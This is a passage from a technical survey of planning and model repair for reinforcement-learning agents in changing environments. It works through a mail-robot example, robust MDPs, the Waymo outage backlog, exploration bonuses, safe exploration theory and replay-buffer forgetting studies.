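where the minimum is over the set of probabilities that the agent considers possible for action a in state s. If the door opens with probability p, trying it takes 70 − 50p seconds on average. A robot that allows for any p between 0.5 and 0.95 plans for 0.5, which means 45 seconds, and takes the 40-second corridor.

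If the door still opens nine times in ten, this caution wastes 15 seconds a trip. If its chance of opening has fallen to 0.5, caution saves 5 seconds, so it breaks even when the probability that the door has changed is 75%. If the possible fall were to 0.1, caution would save 25 seconds and break even at 37.5%. Worst-case planning ignores these probabilities, so it suits cases where the agent cannot estimate them or where the worst outcome is unacceptable. It can also keep the robot in the corridor indefinitely, because there the robot gets no evidence that would narrow its set of possibilities unless it makes a separate check of the door.

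*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) states that finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard for general sets of possible models, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. The agent can then work through the states one by one, as in ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) found in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that, for one kind of rectangular set, robust planning takes almost no extra computation.

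But a rectangular set can make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose a route has three doors, and each normally has a 0.9 chance of opening, which might have fallen to 0.5. With a rectangular set, the agent assumes that the chance has fallen for all three doors, which gives it a 12.5% chance of getting through without delay. If it assumed that the chance had fallen for at most one door, the figure would be 40.5%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, covers several non-rectangular sets, including one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice".

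The choice of set matters more than the algorithm. A natural choice is a confidence interval from past data, which for the door would be about 0.88 to 0.92. This protects the robot from errors due to limited data, but not from a change. Accumulating old data narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the risk that something has changed since the robot collected them.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a set that widens with time. Their agent starts from a snapshot, a model that is correct at time t₀, and assumes that the probabilities can change by at most L per time step. They measure change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. At a later time t, the agent allows for every model within L(t − t₀) of the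 snapshot. The worst of these has a simple form:

P_worst = (1 − λ) P_snapshot + λ P_bad

P_bad gives the worst next state a probability of 1. The weight λ is L(t − t₀) divided by the distance between P_snapshot and P_bad, up to a maximum of 1. The agent also lowers its expected rewards in proportion to the time elapsed.

For the door, we can set the distance between "open" and "stuck" to 1. The worst-case chance of opening is then 0.9 − L(t − t₀). If rust can lower the chance by at most 0.001 per trip, this worst case reaches the break-even value of 0.6 after 300 trips.

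| Trips since the snapshot | Worst-case chance of opening | Worst-case time by the door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 25 seconds | Door |
| 100 | 0.8 | 30 seconds | Door |
| 200 | 0.7 | 35 seconds | Door |
| 400 | 0.5 | 45 seconds | Corridor |

If a caretaker inspects the door every 200 trips and always finds it sound, the robot never has to leave the faster route, so the inspections are the only extra work its caution requires. Without inspections, it will abandon even a perfect door after 300 trips. The guarantee also depends on L. A hinge that bends overnight lowers the chance by 0.4 in a single trip, which is far outside the set.

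Lecarpentier and Rachelson's agent receives an up-to-date model of its environment before every action, so it has to allow only for changes during the plan ahead. An agent that isn't told when its environment changes must also allow for changes since it last had good reason to trust its model. Their algorithm, RATS, searches a tree of possible futures for the best action, assuming the worst allowed probabilities at each step. The tree grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and they searched six steps ahead.

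The researchers tested RATS on a grid with a goal at each end of a bridge and holes along the sides. The goal on the right was closer, but either side might become slippery with time. A planner that assumed the snapshot would stay correct always went right, and RATS always went left. RATS did worse than the other planner when the left side became slippery and better when the right side did. Overall, RATS's results varied less. In the worst 5% of runs, RATS averaged higher than even a planner that knew exactly how the bridge would change, because that planner aimed for the best average over all runs.

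A later comparison shows how much the value of caution depends on the task. In *NS-Gym*, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of changing worlds and varied how much the agent learned about each change. In one series of tests, the agent's chance of moving in its intended direction fell once, without notice, and the planners kept using a snapshot from before the change. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

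| World | New chance of moving as intended | RATS | Ordinary tree search | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Frozen lake | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Bridge | 0.4 | −0.98 | −0.58 | −0.26 |
| Bridge | 0.8 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

RATS did far better than the other two planners on the lake and far worse on the bridge. Its bridge score of −0.01 had a standard error of 0.01, which suggests that in nearly every run it neither fell nor reached a goal. A planner that assumes the worst may rate every crossing as too risky. When the footing was less reliable, RATS fell almost every time anyway.

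In another series of tests, where the worlds kept changing, RATS scored 0.71 on the lake and 0.36 on the bridge, whether or not it was told about the changes. But when ordinary tree search had to balance a pole that kept getting heavier, it averaged 703 points when told about the changes and 149 when not.

### Handing over control

When no plan looks safe, an agent can ask a person for help or switch to a simple fallback, such as stopping. Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the loss from waiting. If a mail robot estimates a 1% risk of damage that would take three hours to repair, the expected loss is 108 seconds, so it should ask if an answer takes one minute, but not if it takes five.

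How long a robot waits for help depends on how many other robots are asking. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask for help once every ten hours on average, and three people can together answer 180 requests an hour. If the problems are unrelated, about 100 requests arrive each hour, and the staff can easily handle them. But if one software update changes how every door behaves, all 1,000 robots may ask within the same hour. The staff would answer 180 of them in that hour, and the last robot in the queue would wait more than four and a half hours.

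Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of how its cars behaved during a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in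 waves.

Waymo's cars could detect that the traffic lights were out, and they already had a suitable rule for dark lights. The confirmation checks they used to handle doubt failed. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but they no longer suited a larger fleet in an outage that covered nearly a third of the city. Waymo's account does not include how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so the effect of adding staff is unknown.

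Stopping also turned out to be a poor fallback. One stopped car is a minor obstruction, but many stopped at busy junctions can block traffic, including emergency vehicles. A designer therefore has to check that a fallback is still safe when the whole fleet uses it at once.

Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This information replaces thousands of separate requests to staff, but if it is wrong, every car will make the same mistake. A power cut is also a fairly simple emergency compared with an earthquake, which could put out the lights, block roads and cut off communication with the staff who answer the cars' requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness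 During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

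## Checking for changes the agent would not otherwise see

The detectors described so far compare a prediction with an outcome, so they miss changes on routes the agent has stopped using. Once the mail robot has switched to the corridor, the door's CUSUM stays the same even if a caretaker fits a new hinge.

An agent is more likely to miss good changes than bad ones, because it has no reason to retry an action it rates poorly. It can also miss bad changes on a route it keeps in reserve. Suppose a robot uses a door and keeps a corridor as its backup. If someone blocks the corridor, the robot is unaffected until the door sticks, and then it has no way through.

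### The blocked path and the shortcut

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports two maze experiments from 1990 that show the difference. The agents belonged to a family called Dyna. For every real step in the maze, each agent took ten imagined steps in its learned model, and it learned from both.

Dyna-AHC gradually adjusted a stored policy. Dyna-Q− stored a value for every action in every state and took the action with the highest value. Dyna-Q+ worked in the same way but added a bonus to actions it had not tried lately:

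bonus = κ√n

Here n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action in that state, and κ is a small constant the designer chooses. The agent treated the bonus as extra reward when planning, so it could head for a neglected corner of the maze from many steps away.

In the blocking maze, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then closed that path, opened a longer one, and gave the agents another 2,000 steps. In the shortcut maze, only a long path existed for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long one open.

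| Agent | After the short path closed | After the shortcut opened |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-AHC | Earned almost nothing more | Kept to the long path |
| Dyna-Q− | Found the other path after about 800 steps | Kept to the long path |
| Dyna-Q+ | Found the other path after about 800 steps | Found the shortcut |

Dyna-Q− didn't need a bonus in the blocking maze, because it kept running into the new barrier and its values for the old path fell. It got no such evidence that the shortcut had opened. Sutton's later textbook with Andrew Barto, reprinted in part in *Worksheet 9* (2019), points out that more planning made the agent less likely to step towards the shortcut, because its model didn't contain one.

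Random exploration would hardly have helped either. An agent that picks one of four directions at random on a tenth of its steps has a 2.5% chance of stepping in any particular wrong direction. If the shortcut lies five such steps off the usual path, the chance of taking all five in a row is about 1 in 100 million.

Dyna-Q+ learned the original long path faster than the others, but the bonus made it keep leaving that path to re-explore. Sutton notes that it earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened. In a maze that never changed, it would eventually fall behind Dyna-Q−. Sutton suggests that an agent might learn to adjust κ to how changeable its world is.

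For the mail robot, suppose the bonus is 0.5√n seconds, where n now counts trips. The robot rates the door 5 seconds worse than the corridor, so it tries the door again after about 100 trips. If the door looked 10 seconds worse, it would wait 400 trips, because the wait grows with the square of the difference. The bonus eventually outweighs any difference, so the agent retries even actions that look very bad. Retrying is harmless when the worst result is a detour.

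### When a check is worth making

A simple rule covers a check that costs c and always reveals the truth. If the agent's belief is stale with probability p, and acting on a stale belief loses L, then acting without a check loses pL on average. The check is worth making when pL exceeds c, that is, when

p > c / L

Suppose c is 1 and L is 500, so the threshold is 0.002. With a hazard rate of 0.001, the chance that something has changed since the last look is 0.001 after one step, 0.001999 after two and 0.002997 after three, so the agent should check from the third step onwards. If a check detected only half of all changes, the threshold would be twice as high.

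The hard part is working out L, because one check can save time on many later trips. A mail robot that overlooks a repaired door loses 15 seconds per trip. A 40-second check takes longer than it could save on one trip, but if it reveals the repair, the robot saves 15 seconds on every later trip too. For a belief that the agent uses repeatedly, it is better to decide how often to check than to apply the rule to each trip separately.

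Suppose the robot checks every N trips. Checking then costs c / N per trip. If a repair happens, it comes on average halfway between two checks, so the robot misses out for about N / 2 trips. With a loss of ℓ per trip and a hazard rate of h, that adds ℓhN / 2 per trip. The total is lowest when

N = √(2c / (ℓh))

If c is 40 seconds, ℓ is 15 and h is 0.001, the robot should check about every 73 trips, and it loses an average of 1.1 seconds per trip to checks and missed repairs. A poor estimate of the hazard rate adds fairly little to this loss. If the robot's estimate is four times too high, it checks twice as often as it should, but its total loss rises by only a quarter.

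A figure of 40 seconds is realistic if the robot can only check the door by using it. A working door sticks one time in ten, and a broken one opens half the time. If the door has been repaired, the robot needs about eight tries to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it has. If the door hasn't been repaired, each try wastes 5 seconds on average, so eight tries waste 40. If the robot could instead check the caretaker's log for the repair in 2 seconds, it should do so every 16 trips, which would reduce its total loss to about 0.24 seconds per trip.

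### Guarantees for a changing world

These calculations need a hazard rate. Theorists have looked for exploration methods that work without one. They judge these methods by dynamic regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always following the best policy for the world as it currently is.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, assume a variation budget, a limit on the total change in rewards and transition probabilities over the whole run. Their agent estimates the world from a sliding window of recent data and plans as if the most favourable world consistent with those estimates were the real one. This optimism leads the agent to explore, because an action with little recent data has a wide margin of error and so might be very good. Ordinary optimism can perform poorly when transition probabilities drift, so Cheung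 and colleagues widen the margins further. Their first algorithm needs the budget as an input. A second algorithm tunes the first without being given the budget and achieves the same regret bound.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, start from an algorithm that does well when the world is almost stationary and convert it into one for changing worlds. It needs to know neither the number of changes, K, nor their total size, Δ. In most of the settings they consider, dynamic regret over T rounds grows no faster than the smaller of

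√(KT) and ∛(ΔT²)

apart from constants and logarithms. The first expression suits sudden changes and the second suits drift. Over 10,000 rounds, four sudden falls of 0.4 give 200 by the first and 543 by the second. Rust that lowers a door's chance of opening by 0.001 on each of 400 trips counts as 400 changes, which gives 2,000 by the first but only 342 by the second, because the changes add up to just 0.4.

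If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the loss per round never falls to zero. With one change every 100 rounds, K is T / 100 and the first expression is T / 10. Because Wei and Luo's rate is the best possible, this limit applies to any agent that must handle every world of that kind.

Regret bounds measure lost reward, not computing time. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how long an agent takes to update its estimate of the best achievable total reward after the smallest possible change, which it already knows about. For one action in one state, some probability moves from one next state to another. They proved that in the worst case each update takes time almost proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in the task, averaged over a long series of updates. With 1,000 states,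 4 actions and 100 steps, that is around 400,000 operations, about as many as recomputing the estimate from scratch. Adding a new action to the model takes much less computing time.

Their proof encodes the hard search problem of finding whether any set in one long list is contained in a set from another. A series of small changes puts each set from the second list into the agent's world in turn, and the best achievable reward shows whether any set from the first list fits inside it. An agent that could update quickly would solve the search problem faster than is possible if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true.

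SETH, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, has since turned out to be false. OpenAI and then Anthropic published refutations in October 2026 (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hardness theorem relied on SETH, so it no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The refutation also doesn't help agents update in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The related Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is still open, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), and might support similar results.

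### Probing and caution

In the early 1960s, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum called the conflict between acting and checking "dual control", because every action both steers a system and provides information about it.

Suppose a robot has to slide a box 10 centimetres, and each unit of push moves the box b centimetres. The robot's estimate of b is 1, with a standard deviation of σ. The push that minimizes the expected squared error is

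u = 10 / (1 + σ²)

A robot that is sure of b pushes with 10 units. If its uncertainty about b, σ, is 1, it pushes with 5, and if σ is 3, it pushes with only 1, because uncertainty about b matters more the harder it pushes. But the information it gains about b grows with the square of the push, so a push of 1 gives it a hundredth as much information as a push of 10. If the floor is also changing, the robot's uncertainty can grow faster than such weak pushes reduce it. Each push is then weaker than the last, and eventually the robot may hardly push at all.

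Engineers call the remedy probing. Here, the agent pushes harder than the immediate task requires so that its later pushes will be more accurate. In principle, an agent could find the ideal amount of probing by planning over its own future beliefs, but this calculation is rarely feasible for realistic problems.

### The danger of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in a dangerous world, an agent that checks often enough to eventually correct any mistake will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof depends on four premises.

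The agent cannot rule out in advance any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes worlds that stay the same for a million steps and then change.

The agent is asymptotically optimal, which means that in every such world its prospects eventually become as good as they can be, given the situation it is in by then. This is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because an agent stuck in a trap still meets it by doing as well as the trap allows.

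In the real world, nothing the agent can do brings almost the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

Finally, the agent keeps facing a situation that it could recognize and in which some course of action would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability.

Suppose a robot has driven down a dangerous staircase ten times, survived, and never does so again. Everything it has seen also fits a world exactly like the real one, except that an eleventh descent brings the maximum reward forever. If that world were real, the robot would miss that reward forever and would not be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it therefore has to go down an eleventh time, then by the same reasoning a twelfth, and so on without end. If each descent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 descents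 and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction at some point becomes impossible for good. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false, because they disregard the possibility of catastrophe. Agents designed for low regret under this assumption are known to fall into traps in environments that contain them.

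We should give up the premise that an agent should be asymptotically optimal. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tested it. Few people would call that irrational. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, but agents have finite lives. If a robot makes 1,000 checks, each with a one in a million chance of wrecking it, its total risk is only about 0.1%.

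A Bayesian agent can decide that checking again isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example much like the shortcut maze. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives either nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or nothing forever. The agent assigns "never" a probability of one half and treats late steps as less likely than early ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries the second action again.

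That decision depends on a prior under which the action becomes less and less likely to start yielding rewards. If the agent instead assumed a constant hazard rate of 0.001, checking again would be worthwhile once the chance that the action had started yielding rewards passed 1/11, which would happen 96 steps after the last failure.

### A belief the agent never tests

A prior can also keep an agent from ever checking. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that gives some probability to every computable world. They prove that for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected reward stays above a small chosen level.

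The mail robot illustrates the construction. Suppose reward is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot gives probability 10/11 to the hypothesis that touching the door ends all reward forever and 1/11 to its ordinary beliefs. Touching the door is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the robot would expect the maximum reward behind it under its ordinary beliefs. The robot therefore stays in the corridor as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 there.

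The two hypotheses make identical predictions about the corridor. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their probabilities unchanged, and after a million trips the robot still assigns a probability of 10/11 to the door being deadly. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The robot has reasoned correctly, and the truth was among its hypotheses from the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to a wider range of hypothesis classes.

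Leike and Hutter mention two remedies, extra exploration and optimism. Both make an agent take actions that seem unwise given its own beliefs. If a designer adds enough of either to guarantee that the agent corrects every false belief, then by the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the designer cannot also guarantee that the agent will never take a fatal risk to discover an error.

### Cheap and reversible checks

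The conflict is much less severe when the agent can check a belief without acting on it. The robot could watch through a window while someone else uses the door, or ask the caretaker. Similarly, a language-model agent can reread a file before editing it. Watching could even undermine a dogmatic prior. If a second robot of the same make goes through the door unharmed, that is the first evidence against the hypothesis that the door is deadly, unless the hypothesis applies only to the first robot.

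The earlier formula can account for risk if the expected delay from an accident is added to the time a check takes. Suppose each check of the door has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrecking the robot, and replacing it takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. This adds an expected 100 seconds to the 40 the check already takes, and the best interval rises from 73 trips to 137. Reading a log entry or looking through the window carries no such risk, so the robot can do either as often as time allows. But no amount of looking would rule out the world in which going down the staircase an eleventh time brings endless reward.

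An agent can also leave exploration to someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and it hands over control less and less often. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be an expert at the task. Mentee is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor, so if the mentor never tries the door, Mentee may never learn that someone has repaired it.

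Other methods restrict an agent to actions that will probably let it return to where it started. This suits the mail robot, which can usually back away from a stuck door and lose only 30 seconds. But the agent judges whether it can return by using the same model that may be out of date. If someone has fitted a lock that closes behind the robot, the agent will still class a trip through the door as reversible. The first check after a long absence should therefore be safe even if the way back has changed, such as looking through the doorway before going in.

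## Repairing the model after a change

Once an alarm or a check reveals a change, the agent has to correct its model. This is easy if the model is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The mail robot can replace the 0.9 for its door and leave every other entry alone. A world model has no separate entries to replace. The same weights in its network contribute to many predictions, so the agent can only correct it by training it on data.

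Retraining the model on old and new records together causes problems, and so does retraining it on new records alone. Suppose the robot has tried the changed door 100 times. If it trains on random samples from its replay buffer, ten in every eleven of its door records will be stale. If it trains only on the new records, the weights shift to fit the door, which can also change the model's predictions for the corridor. Researchers call this loss of old knowledge catastrophic forgetting, a term that Wan and colleagues trace to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen.

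### The Local Change Adaptation test

Harm van Seijen and colleagues designed a test in 2020 that exposes both problems, and Wan and colleagues simplified it two years later. It is the test with two exits, worth 4 points and 2, in which the first exit's reward falls to 1. It has three phases:

1. The agent learns the original rewards, starting each episode at a random place.
2. The reward falls without notice. The agent now starts every episode in the zone around the first exit, and it can't leave the zone without ending the episode.
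3. The rewards stay as they were in phase 2, but the agent again starts anywhere.

The researchers pause the learning at intervals and measure how well the agent does from starting points all over the world. To score well in phase 2, the agent has to correct one fact and remember the rest. Phase 3 shows whether the agent can learn the new task at all when it has data from everywhere.

Wan and colleagues ran two versions each of PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two targets in place of exits. One version kept all its old records, while the other emptied its buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. The second version was therefore, in effect, told when the world changed. Neither version adapted in phase 2. DreamerV2 still overestimated the first target's reward at the end of the phase when it kept its old records, and when its buffer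 was emptied it learned that reward correctly but got the rewards everywhere else wrong. The agents that kept their old records also did poorly in phase 3.

Stale records mislead the planner. A model that predicts each target's reward as the average in its buffer will predict a higher reward for the first target than for the second as long as more than a third of its records of the first target are old.

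Wan and colleagues concluded that a large buffer causes interference from old data and a small one causes forgetting. They also found two faults that better data would not fix. One simple method updated only the value of the agent's current state, so the values of states outside the zone never reflected the lower reward. Another predicted two steps ahead as if the agent would still follow its old policy. A planner with a simpler, linear model did adapt, because learning about one state affected its predictions for only a few others. When the researchers replaced the linear model with a neural network, no buffer size they tried was good enough.

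### Forgetting place by place

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by deleting old records only near new ones. The agent first explores at random and trains a small network to place states on a kind of map, where states one action apart lie close together. The map then stays fixed. Whenever a new record arrives, the agent looks up the stored records whose starting states are close to the new one's on the map. If their number has reached a set limit, it deletes the oldest.

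This gives each place its own sliding window. With a limit of 100 records per place, the mail robot would lose its last stale record of the door after 100 new tries but keep its records of the corridor, however old they were.

Local forgetting worked in all the 2023 tests. In a task with an underpowered car on a hill, it came close to the best possible score in phase 2 with about 30,000 stored records, while an ordinary buffer holding 4.5 million failed. In a small grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers also did well at first but declined as new records crowded out those from the rest of the grid. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted with local forgetting. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 estimated the first target's reward at about 2.5, halfway between the old and new values and still above the 2 points available elsewhere.

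These tests changed only rewards. If a door jams permanently, the rooms on either side of it become far apart, but a fixed map still shows them as neighbours. The agent might then delete its records of one room while exploring the other. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues accept that the map would need updating if the dynamics changed. Local forgetting also repairs the model only in places the agent revisits. If new polish made every floor in the building slippery, the robot would have to relearn each corridor separately.

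*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model as well as the data. Its agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own buffer and network. In every run it formed three groups, one for each exit and one for everywhere else. When a classifier flags a reward in one group as unlike those seen before, the agent empties that group's buffer and retrains only that group's network. This was much faster than local forgetting. Three networks took three times the memory and computing time of one, but a second version, with one shared network and a separate reward output for each group, took about as much as an ordinary agent.

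Alver and colleagues also tried a harder test, with noisy rewards and a floor that became slippery around the first exit in phase 2. The results were similar, but they are weak evidence that the method can handle changed dynamics. After a change, the shared version freezes everything except one reward output, so it can't have learned about the slippery floor. It did well because the best plan from most places was to head for the other exit. The classifier would also be of little use to the mail robot, because the robot has met stuck doors before.

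### Discarding old data or restarting the model

Some changes affect every place at once, as when a robot picks up a heavy load. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compared three responses to such a change on a single task, teaching a simulated two-legged body to walk. Yang trained a DreamerV3 agent for 150,000 frames (steps of the simulation) and saved it with its replay buffer. Copies then continued training until Yang either doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength.

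One copy continued as before with its whole buffer. The second reset the part of its world model that predicts the dynamics, but kept its policy and the encoder that interprets its observations. The third kept everything it had learned and cut its buffer to the latest 10,000 records. At first these were all stale too, but new records gradually replaced them. The table gives the average score per episode over three runs.

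| Change | Frames since the change | Carry on as before | Restart the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | All 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | All 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

The agent that carried on as before never recovered. The agent that restarted its dynamics model collapsed a second time while the new model learned from scratch, then almost caught up with the agent that had discarded its data. Yang treats their later scores as a tie because the gap was within the variation between runs. None of the agents returned to the earlier score of about 900, though that may be impossible for a body with half its motor strength.

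Yang triggered each response in the table at the moment of the change, so the agents did not have to detect it. For doubled gravity only, Yang also tested detection and response together, using a CUSUM test that compares the world model's prediction error with the recent average of that error. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it. From frame 30,000 onwards, the agent with the detector beat the one that carried on as before by 203 points, the same margin as when Yang supplied the timing. A delay of 1,000 frames matters little when the stale records take at least 10,000 frames to leave the buffer. Using a moving average keeps the agent's own learning from setting off the alarm, but it could also hide a slow drift.

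All three runs started from the same trained agent, so they are weaker evidence than three independent runs would be. It is also unclear whether the restarted model kept training on old records. Yang describes the restart as a replacement for discarding data, but also writes that the two responses differ only in whether the agent discards its learned dynamics.

When Yang multiplied gravity by 1.5 instead of 2, the agent that carried on as before recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old data was still valid, and discarding it did more harm than keeping the stale part.

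What changed may matter as well as how much it changed. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) compares two agents on a simulated arm. The agent that fitted its model to recent data recovered faster when the forearm's length changed, while the agent that used all its data recovered faster when the goals moved. Moving a goal doesn't change the arm's dynamics, so old data about the arm stays correct. But the agent using recent data also changed its policy more cautiously, which Rajeswaran and colleagues say partly explains its slow response to the new goals.

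### How much to forget

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how much weight old data deserves. Let M be the size of the change, V_new the squared standard error of an estimate from new data alone, and V_old the same for old data. The best weight on the old estimate is

V_new / (M² + V_old + V_new)

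Stale data adds M² to the old estimate's squared error, and a shortage of new data adds V_new to the new estimate's squared error. The table applies the formula to the mail robot's door, with 1,000 tries from before the change.

| New chance of opening | Weight on old data after 20 new tries | After 200 new tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 98% | 83% |
| 0.85 | 71% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 7% |
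| 0.5 | 7% | 1% |

If the chance has fallen to 0.85, the old estimate is wrong by 0.05, but an estimate from 20 new tries is typically wrong by 0.08, so the robot should rely mostly on its old record at first. If it must use either all its data or only the new tries, it should drop the old data after 20 new tries when the chance has moved by more than about 0.09, and after 100 when it has moved by more than about 0.04. But the robot doesn't know M, and its only evidence about M comes from the same new tries.

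Yang and colleagues tested the choice of which records to keep on the same walking task, with five runs per condition. The table compares an agent that kept its whole buffer, one that kept only the latest 10,000 records, and one that kept records from a wide range of past experience.

| Change | Whole buffer | Latest 10,000 | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |
| Motor strength halved | 177 | 323 | 387 |
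| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternates every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |

In the first two rows, keeping only recent data loses 201 points if nothing has changed and gains 146 if the motors have lost half their strength. With those figures, discarding the older data raises the expected score only if the agent is at least 58% sure that the motors have weakened this much. The threshold would be lower for an agent that let its buffer grow again after a false alarm.

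The size of the change also mattered. Keeping only recent data did harm when the motors lost 30% of their strength and helped when they lost 50%, with the crossover somewhere above 40%. Yang and colleagues propose a rule that discards old data only if the estimated loss is at least 40% and a record's age reliably indicates whether it is stale. They estimate the loss from how much the joints speed up for a given motor command, so the rule requires no inside knowledge of the simulator. But it requires the complete recording of a run, so it can't yet guide an agent during that run.

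The formula does not explain why the varied sample did so well after permanent changes even though its buffer kept some stale data. One possible reason is that the formula concerns a single quantity, whereas a walking robot has to predict what happens in many postures. Varied records may protect it from forgetting the rarer ones.

An agent that can't reliably detect changes can discard old data on a schedule. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* tested this on a pendulum whose motor rapidly lost power. Agents recovered if they cleared their data at regular intervals or kept only recent episodes, but an agent that trained on everything did not. Judging by the top row of the table above, though, such a schedule could hurt an agent in a world that stays the same.

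### Replaying old data less often

An agent can also keep all its records and change how often it trains on each. Kauvar and colleagues did this in a method called Curious Replay, which samples each record in proportion to

c βᵛ + (|L| + ε)^α

Here v is the number of times the agent has already trained on the record, L is the world model's error on the record when the agent last trained on it, and the other letters are constants. With c at 10,000 and β at 0.7, the first term falls from 10,000 for a new record to about 280 after ten replays. With this change, the agent that had been slow to touch the magenta ball touched it more than six times faster.

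Curious Replay also caused little forgetting. When the researchers took the ball away a million steps later, the world model's predictions about it did not get worse. Emptying the buffer at that point made them much worse.

Unlike a new ball in an empty arena, a bent hinge makes the old records false. Once the model has learned how the changed door behaves, it predicts these stale records badly, so the second term in the formula would increase their share of the training. Kauvar and colleagues note that they did not design the method for changes in reward like those in the two-exit test.

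Yang and colleagues tried the opposite rule, which gives less weight to records that the model predicts badly. After the motors lost half their strength, it scored 163, no better than random sampling, which scored 177. This is probably because the model predicts the new records badly just after a change, so the rule gives them less weight. A large prediction error means that a record doesn't match the model, but either could be out of date.

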